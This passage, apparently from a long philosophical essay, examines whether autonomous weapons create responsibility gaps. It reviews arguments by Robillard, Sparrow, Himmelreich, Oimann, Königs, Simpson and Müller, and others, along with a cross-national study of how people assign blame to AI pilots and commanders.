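Himmelreich's description of what the commander controls has a weakness. His probabilistic outcome is that the weapon goes into action and then bombs either some targets or none. One or the other must happen, so the commander strictly controls only whether to deploy the weapon, and Sparrow never denied that. Deployment is a serious matter because of the risk it carries. The dispute is then about whether being responsible for a risk amounts to being responsible for the deaths that result.

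Himmelreich sets out three claims that cannot all be true: the commander did not control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. He rejects the third. Other philosophers would reject one of the first two. Some accept a weaker notion of control, on which the commander did control the bombing. Others deny that responsibility requires control, and say that people can be responsible for anything that traces back to an earlier choice they made, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash he could no longer prevent. On either of these views, the commander can be responsible for the deaths themselves.

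Himmelreich's own choice creates a problem, because his three-part definition implies that there is still a gap if nobody is responsible for the particular bombing. To avoid this, he suggests that the sentence "the killer is responsible for the first victim's death" may be true because the killer had control over the risk. The same could hold for a commander, but Himmelreich concedes that this depends on how we interpret such sentences.

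This would probably not satisfy Sparrow, who wants somebody to be morally and legally responsible for each death. Himmelreich argues that the commander must explain the decision and perhaps apologise, but he leaves open when the commander also deserves blame. Even so, his argument supports Robillard where he most needs it. It gives a reason to hold people responsible for a machine that plans skilfully but understands nothing about morality, without settling whether the machine really decides.

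### Would a responsible machine have interests?

Robillard's third step is that a responsible machine would have rights or at least interests. He needs this step for his warning that we might wrong such machines, not to show that there is no responsibility gap. Sparrow similarly concludes, from his view of punishment, that a responsible machine would be a full "moral person".

Something can have interests without being responsible for its actions, as babies and dogs do. Robillard neglects this when he adds to his fourth step that a weapon would have no interests worth our concern if it were not an agent. A weapon that could feel pain but understood no more about morality than a dog does would not be responsible for anything, but we could still treat it cruelly.

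It is harder to say whether something could be responsible without having interests. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a moral agent need not be conscious, meaning that it need not have experiences that feel like something from the inside. Semler imagines a team of engineers and philosophers who can give a robot any ability except consciousness, and asks whether they could make it a moral agent. The robot would need to act on its own beliefs and desires, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why some actions are wrong.

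Semler argues that none of these abilities depends on feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, yet the belief can lead someone to pack a passport. A robot that had never felt pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, and could take a longer route to avoid injuring a bystander. It could also explain why injuring the bystander would have been wrong and apply that explanation to new cases. Humans already make moral judgments about experiences they cannot imagine, for example that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer.

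The philosopher Carissa Véliz objects that people can understand kinds of pain they have never felt only because they have felt some pain. Semler's examples do not fully answer this, because the people in them are all conscious and lack only a particular experience. Semler grants the point and accepts that no known being understands morality without being conscious. Semler concludes, more modestly, that those who think consciousness is necessary must explain what it contributes. Some philosophers would say that it contributes the emotions on which responsibility depends, and Semler does not expect to persuade them.

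Semler's argument bears on both sides of Robillard's dispute. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser suggested in 2015 that moral judgment might require felt experience, and Semler names them among its opponents. Robillard believes that no program will ever be conscious, and infers from this that no weapon will ever be an agent. If Semler is right, that inference fails, and Robillard would need another reason to think that killer robots are impossible.

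His third step would also be in doubt. Semler observes that if only conscious beings have interests that count morally, a robot could be a moral agent without having such interests. An army might then own a weapon that was responsible for a massacre but could be switched off without being wronged. Robillard would have to say there was no responsibility gap, since the weapon was responsible. But by Sparrow's standard nobody could punish the weapon, because it could not suffer, and the families of the dead would be no better off.

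## Who answers for the harm when no one was careless?

If Robillard is right that the weapon is not an agent, his argument requires that the people who built and used it be responsible for the harm it does. Sometimes they clearly are, as when an engineer programs a weapon to hunt civilians or a commander sends it on an unlawful attack. Oimann calls these the easy cases. In the hard cases, the weapon does harm although nobody acted carelessly or with bad intentions.

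Oimann objects that many writers who deny the gap never deal with the hard cases. They point out that we can always blame somebody for something, such as the engineer who designed the recognition software. But philosophers who believe in the gap are asking more narrowly whether any individual is morally responsible for what the weapon did on this occasion. The duty to design a weapon well doesn't replace the duty to use it well. For example, a rifle maker is responsible for whether the rifle is safe to fire, but that doesn't settle who is responsible when it kills someone.

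UN investigators reported in 2021 that a Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya without a data link to an operator. If the manufacturer had tested the drone's software badly, we could blame the manufacturer for that. Oimann would still ask who was responsible for the attack on those soldiers. She accepts that developers now make some targeting decisions that soldiers used to make in the field, so developers might be responsible for how a weapon is used as well as for its design. But she thinks nobody has properly explained how they could be responsible for its use.

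Robillard has a reasonable explanation of who is responsible for harm when someone was careless. If a mechanic skips a brake check and the brakes then fail, he is responsible for the crash as well as the missed check, because the check is meant to prevent crashes. Similarly, a developer who never tests whether a weapon recognises a white flag is responsible when it bombs people who are waving one. But this explanation relies on a neglected duty to connect the person with the harm. In the hard cases no one neglected a duty, so Oimann's objection still applies.

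### Many hands

Robillard regards the hard cases as an ordinary problem of collective action. Philosophers use the term "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many contributors. Dennis Thompson first used the term about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing.

Suppose one company trains a weapon's software on pictures of soldiers surrendering in summer. Another company tests it to the standard in the contract, which doesn't mention winter. A commander who trusts the test certificate uses the weapon in snow, where it fails to detect white flags. Everyone did what their job required. Investigators would first have to find out who did what, and good records would help. But Oimann points out that even knowing exactly what each person contributed might not be enough to assign responsibility, because it can seem right to hold the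 whole group responsible but unfair to hold any one member responsible.

She also thinks that Robillard's comparison is mistaken, because in a case of many hands the group is still responsible. A responsibility gap also doesn't depend on the number of people involved. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who designs, builds, programs and dispatches an autonomous vehicle by herself, and notes that Robillard uses a similar case. Königs's engineer makes no effort to reduce the risks, so she is responsible when the vehicle injures bystanders. If she had instead taken every reasonable precaution, and the vehicle had injured them because of something it had learned on the road, it would be just as hard to say whether she was responsible, even though she worked alone. Robillard would have to call the injury an accident, without appealing to the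 problem of many hands.

When a harm does involve large organisations, Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, proposes holding the organisations themselves responsible. Taylor grants that sometimes no individual is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. But some organisations are group agents, meaning that they can make decisions and act on them, as a company does through its board. Taylor argues that assigning responsibilities to group agents in the military-industrial complex, and to the complex as a whole, may close the gap or at least make it less harmful. In the snow example, this could mean penalising the companies and the defence ministry that agreed on an inadequate test.

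This proposal is awkward for Robillard, who thinks the weapon is an institution in physical form. If an institution can be responsible when none of its members is, he needs to explain why the weapon can't be. He could say that a company, unlike a weapon, contains people who understand an accusation and can change the procedure that led to it. But that would concede that it matters, after all, whether software or people carry out a procedure. Philosophers also disagree about whether organisations are fit to be blamed. According to Oimann, Himmelreich classes groups as minimal agents, so a company would be like the autonomous weapons Himmelreich describes, able to make decisions but not to answer for them.

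Wood (2024), replying to a later article by Taylor, thinks such theories are seldom needed. In almost every case, Wood argues, one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Oimann disputes that they are responsible for everything that follows.

Miller (2025) assigns responsibility to individuals, who share it. He describes a soldier who sees a man digging and reports that the man may be planting a bomb. Analysts study drone video and confirm the report, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each intentionally does one part of the job to achieve a shared end. Miller holds that each is responsible for his or her own part and, jointly with the others, for the death, and that no one's responsibility shrinks as more people join in.

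Miller's account works well when the crew kills the man they meant to kill. Its implications are less clear when a weapon bombs people whom nobody wanted to harm, because no one shared that end. Miller answers that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that results from deploying it, and that designers and manufacturers share that responsibility. Robillard says much the same, but Miller adds that institutions can create new responsibilities. An army could make a particular officer responsible for checking each target the software proposes, and that officer would then have to answer for any failure to check. Miller also concludes that weapons no human can override should be prohibited, so one can deny the responsibility gap without accepting the weapons.

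Assigning these roles requires agreement about who may limit a weapon's use, and in 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree. Anthropic refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could ensure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The government refused any restrictions and argued in court that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

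### When is a wrongful death an accident?

Robillard's genuine accidents are harms that nobody could have foreseen. But engineers foresee many failures and accept them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller base their account of blame on this practice.

Simpson and Müller begin with a bridge whose designers specify the conditions it must withstand, such as temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees, a magnitude 5 earthquake and vehicles of up to 5 tons. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. It reflects the cost of building the bridge, its value, the harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. If someone drives a 7-ton lorry across and the bridge falls, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But it may fall in a flood that comes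 once in 300 years. Making it strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere, so any deaths are nobody's fault.

For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product is safe enough. Simpson and Müller suppose that an anti-malaria drug may acceptably cause hallucinations in no more than 1 patient in 1,000. If one patient hallucinates, we can't tell whether the drug meets that standard until we know what happened to many others. They think the company selling the drug is responsible for the hallucinations, and may owe compensation, because it knows the drug can cause them. But if the drug is worth having despite the risk, the company doesn't deserve blame for selling it.

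Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. Governments would have to set the standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to keep within the specified conditions of use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their duty, a robot might still attack, say, 1 civilian for every 100 combatants, and no one would be blameworthy. They call this a "blameworthiness gap" and think it can be morally acceptable if the robots put enemy civilians at less risk than an army of human soldiers would, and if that risk is as low as the technology allows.

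Simpson and Müller respond to the worry that it is unfair for an army to make its own soldiers safe while leaving foreign civilians exposed to its machines' mistakes. They use a numerical example, partly taken from the philosopher James Lenman. Imagine 20 million people who each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of being killed, so about 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but a million people face five times the danger for everyone else's benefit, which seems wrong. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and reduces it to 1 in a million for the other half. The benefits are unequal, but everyone is safer. Simpson and Müller think that good enough robots would be like the second policy, because they would remove the risk to soldiers and reduce the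 risk to civilians.

They compare a war fought by robots with the same war fought by human soldiers. But if having robots made a government more willing to go to war, some civilians would be endangered by a war that would otherwise not have happened.

The tolerance level also reveals a difficulty in Robillard's account. People who approve a weapon that will hit 1 civilian for every 100 combatants know that it will, though they don't know which civilians. By his test of what people knew and could have avoided, they are responsible, so these deaths are not what he calls genuine accidents. Himmelreich's argument that control over a risk is enough for responsibility supports the same conclusion. Robillard could agree and add, with Simpson and Müller, that people can be responsible for a harm without deserving blame for it.

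Sparrow accepts occasional accidents, but he objects to a weapon if typically no one is responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks this is partly why anti-personnel mines are wrong, since nobody takes responsibility for deciding which people they kill.

A robot might fail Sparrow's test because it was well regulated. Suppose that in one campaign human troops would wrongly kill 50 civilians, 30 through carelessness or malice and 20 through blameless mistakes. Robots would wrongly kill 10, all through failures that the standard allowed. The share of these deaths for which no one was to blame would be 100% with robots and 40% with troops. Yet the robots would leave only 10 families with nobody to blame, half as many as the troops would. The word "typically" in Sparrow's test suggests that the proportion matters, but it is hard to see why it should matter more than the number of people who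 die.

A defence ministry could give a victim's relatives some of the answers that Sparrow demands for them, without admitting fault. It could tell the family who approved the weapon, what error rate they accepted and why, and it could pay compensation. Oimann might reply that the ministry would be answering for its policy and not for the attack on this particular victim. But if the weapon is not an agent, nobody decided to attack this particular victim, so anyone who answers for the death can answer only for the decisions to approve the weapon and send it out.

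### Does a gap need to worry anyone?

Königs is willing to suppose that genuine responsibility gaps exist, but he argues that they need not trouble us. A weapon's autonomy does not excuse a person who uses it recklessly or maliciously, so a gap can arise only when everyone took proper care. Gaps would therefore not encourage bad behaviour, because careless people could still be blamed, sued for compensation or punished.

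Königs does not think a gap would violate the rules of war either. Those rules require armies to attack only military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and use the least harmful means available. An army can obey all of them even if nobody is responsible for what its weapons do, and if it breaks them, finding a culprit does not undo the violation. Königs also doubts that respect for the enemy requires a responsible person. A government could show respect by building monuments to the dead, or commanders could observe a minute's silence. The best way to show it would be to avoid killing civilians, which might require autonomous weapons.

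Königs is right that careless people would still deserve blame, but deterrence depends on what investigators can prove. In 2017, a reader commenting on Robillard's Oxford post suggested that there could be a gap in practice even if not in principle, because it may be very hard to measure how a weapon's autonomy affects each person's responsibility. A developer who had skipped important tests could blame the software's unpredictable learning, and a court might be unable to disprove it. The monuments are also a poor substitute for what Sparrow says relatives are owed, since they don't explain why someone died.

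Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs's position contradicts itself. Champagne argues that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity must bother someone to be a calamity. This is correct if a gap is defined as a harm for which someone ought to be responsible. But Königs had already said that, on such a definition, he would deny that gaps exist. The definition does not settle whether anyone ought to be responsible when a weapon kills a civilian though no one was careless.

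Champagne also argues that Königs underestimates autonomy. We usually infer that a manufacturer was negligent from the harm its product does, but if a robot makes its own choices, nothing connects the harm to what the manufacturer did. Champagne compares such a robot to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are small cowboys that choose their own direction. He asks whether we would give police officers guns like that. Presumably we would not, but this suggests that an officer who fired one in a crowded street would be reckless, and so responsible on Königs's view. Champagne's argument is also only about robots with something like free will, which he says nobody has built, so it does not apply to a weapon that is not an agent. He advises either not releasing such robots or making people accept responsibility in advance for what the robots do. The second option resembles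 Miller's proposal to create new roles.

### Whom do people blame?

Robillard fears that talk of gaps gives people an excuse to avoid responsibility. The philosopher John Danaher had raised a related worry in 2016. He suggested that when a robot does serious harm, people want to punish someone even if nobody deserves it. He called this mismatch a retribution gap, and worried that it could lead people to punish the wrong person.

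Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested how people assign blame in a version of Sparrow's surrender case. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention check, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the language used. Participants read that General Smith had sent an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, and that its pilot had bombed a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an artificial intelligence "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was, and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

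Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. They held the AI pilot less morally responsible than the human one, and the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The table shows these differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one.

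| Country | Participants | AI pilot less responsible than human pilot | General more responsible when he sent the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

When Kneer and Christen averaged the ratings for the pilot and the general, they found no significant difference between the two versions. Participants seem to have given the general the blame they did not give the machine. They still gave the machine some blame. In the United States and Germany its average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of the scale, and in Japan it was not clearly above or below. Sparrow had expected people to "baulk" at the idea that a machine could be morally responsible, but these participants did not.

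The general's higher rating counts against the fear that people will let commanders escape blame by using machines. But Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people who delegated a task to a machine escaped more punishment than those who delegated it to a human. Robillard worries about how philosophical talk affects the people who design and use weapons, and neither result tests that directly. Kneer and Christen asked members of the public, did not tell them about responsibility gaps, and did not ask about the programmers. They also described EMEX2 as making its own decisions, which Robillard denies that any weapon does, so some participants may have blamed it because they took the description literally.

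People may also blame a machine without thinking that punishment would achieve much. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), respondents assigned responsibility and punishment to AI systems and robots. On average, they thought the machines could learn from their mistakes, but did not believe that punishment would give them what they deserved or deter them from future offences.

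Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept Kneer and Christen's findings. Someone who agrees with Robillard will say that the participants rightly blamed the general, while someone who agrees with Sparrow will say that they blamed him for a decision he did not control. Participants were not asked whether the general had been careless, and those who blamed him may have assumed that he had. Kraaijeveld (2019) argues in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when a robot does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. If General Smith had good evidence that the aircraft would recognise a surrender, the participants' willingness to blame him would not make him guilty.
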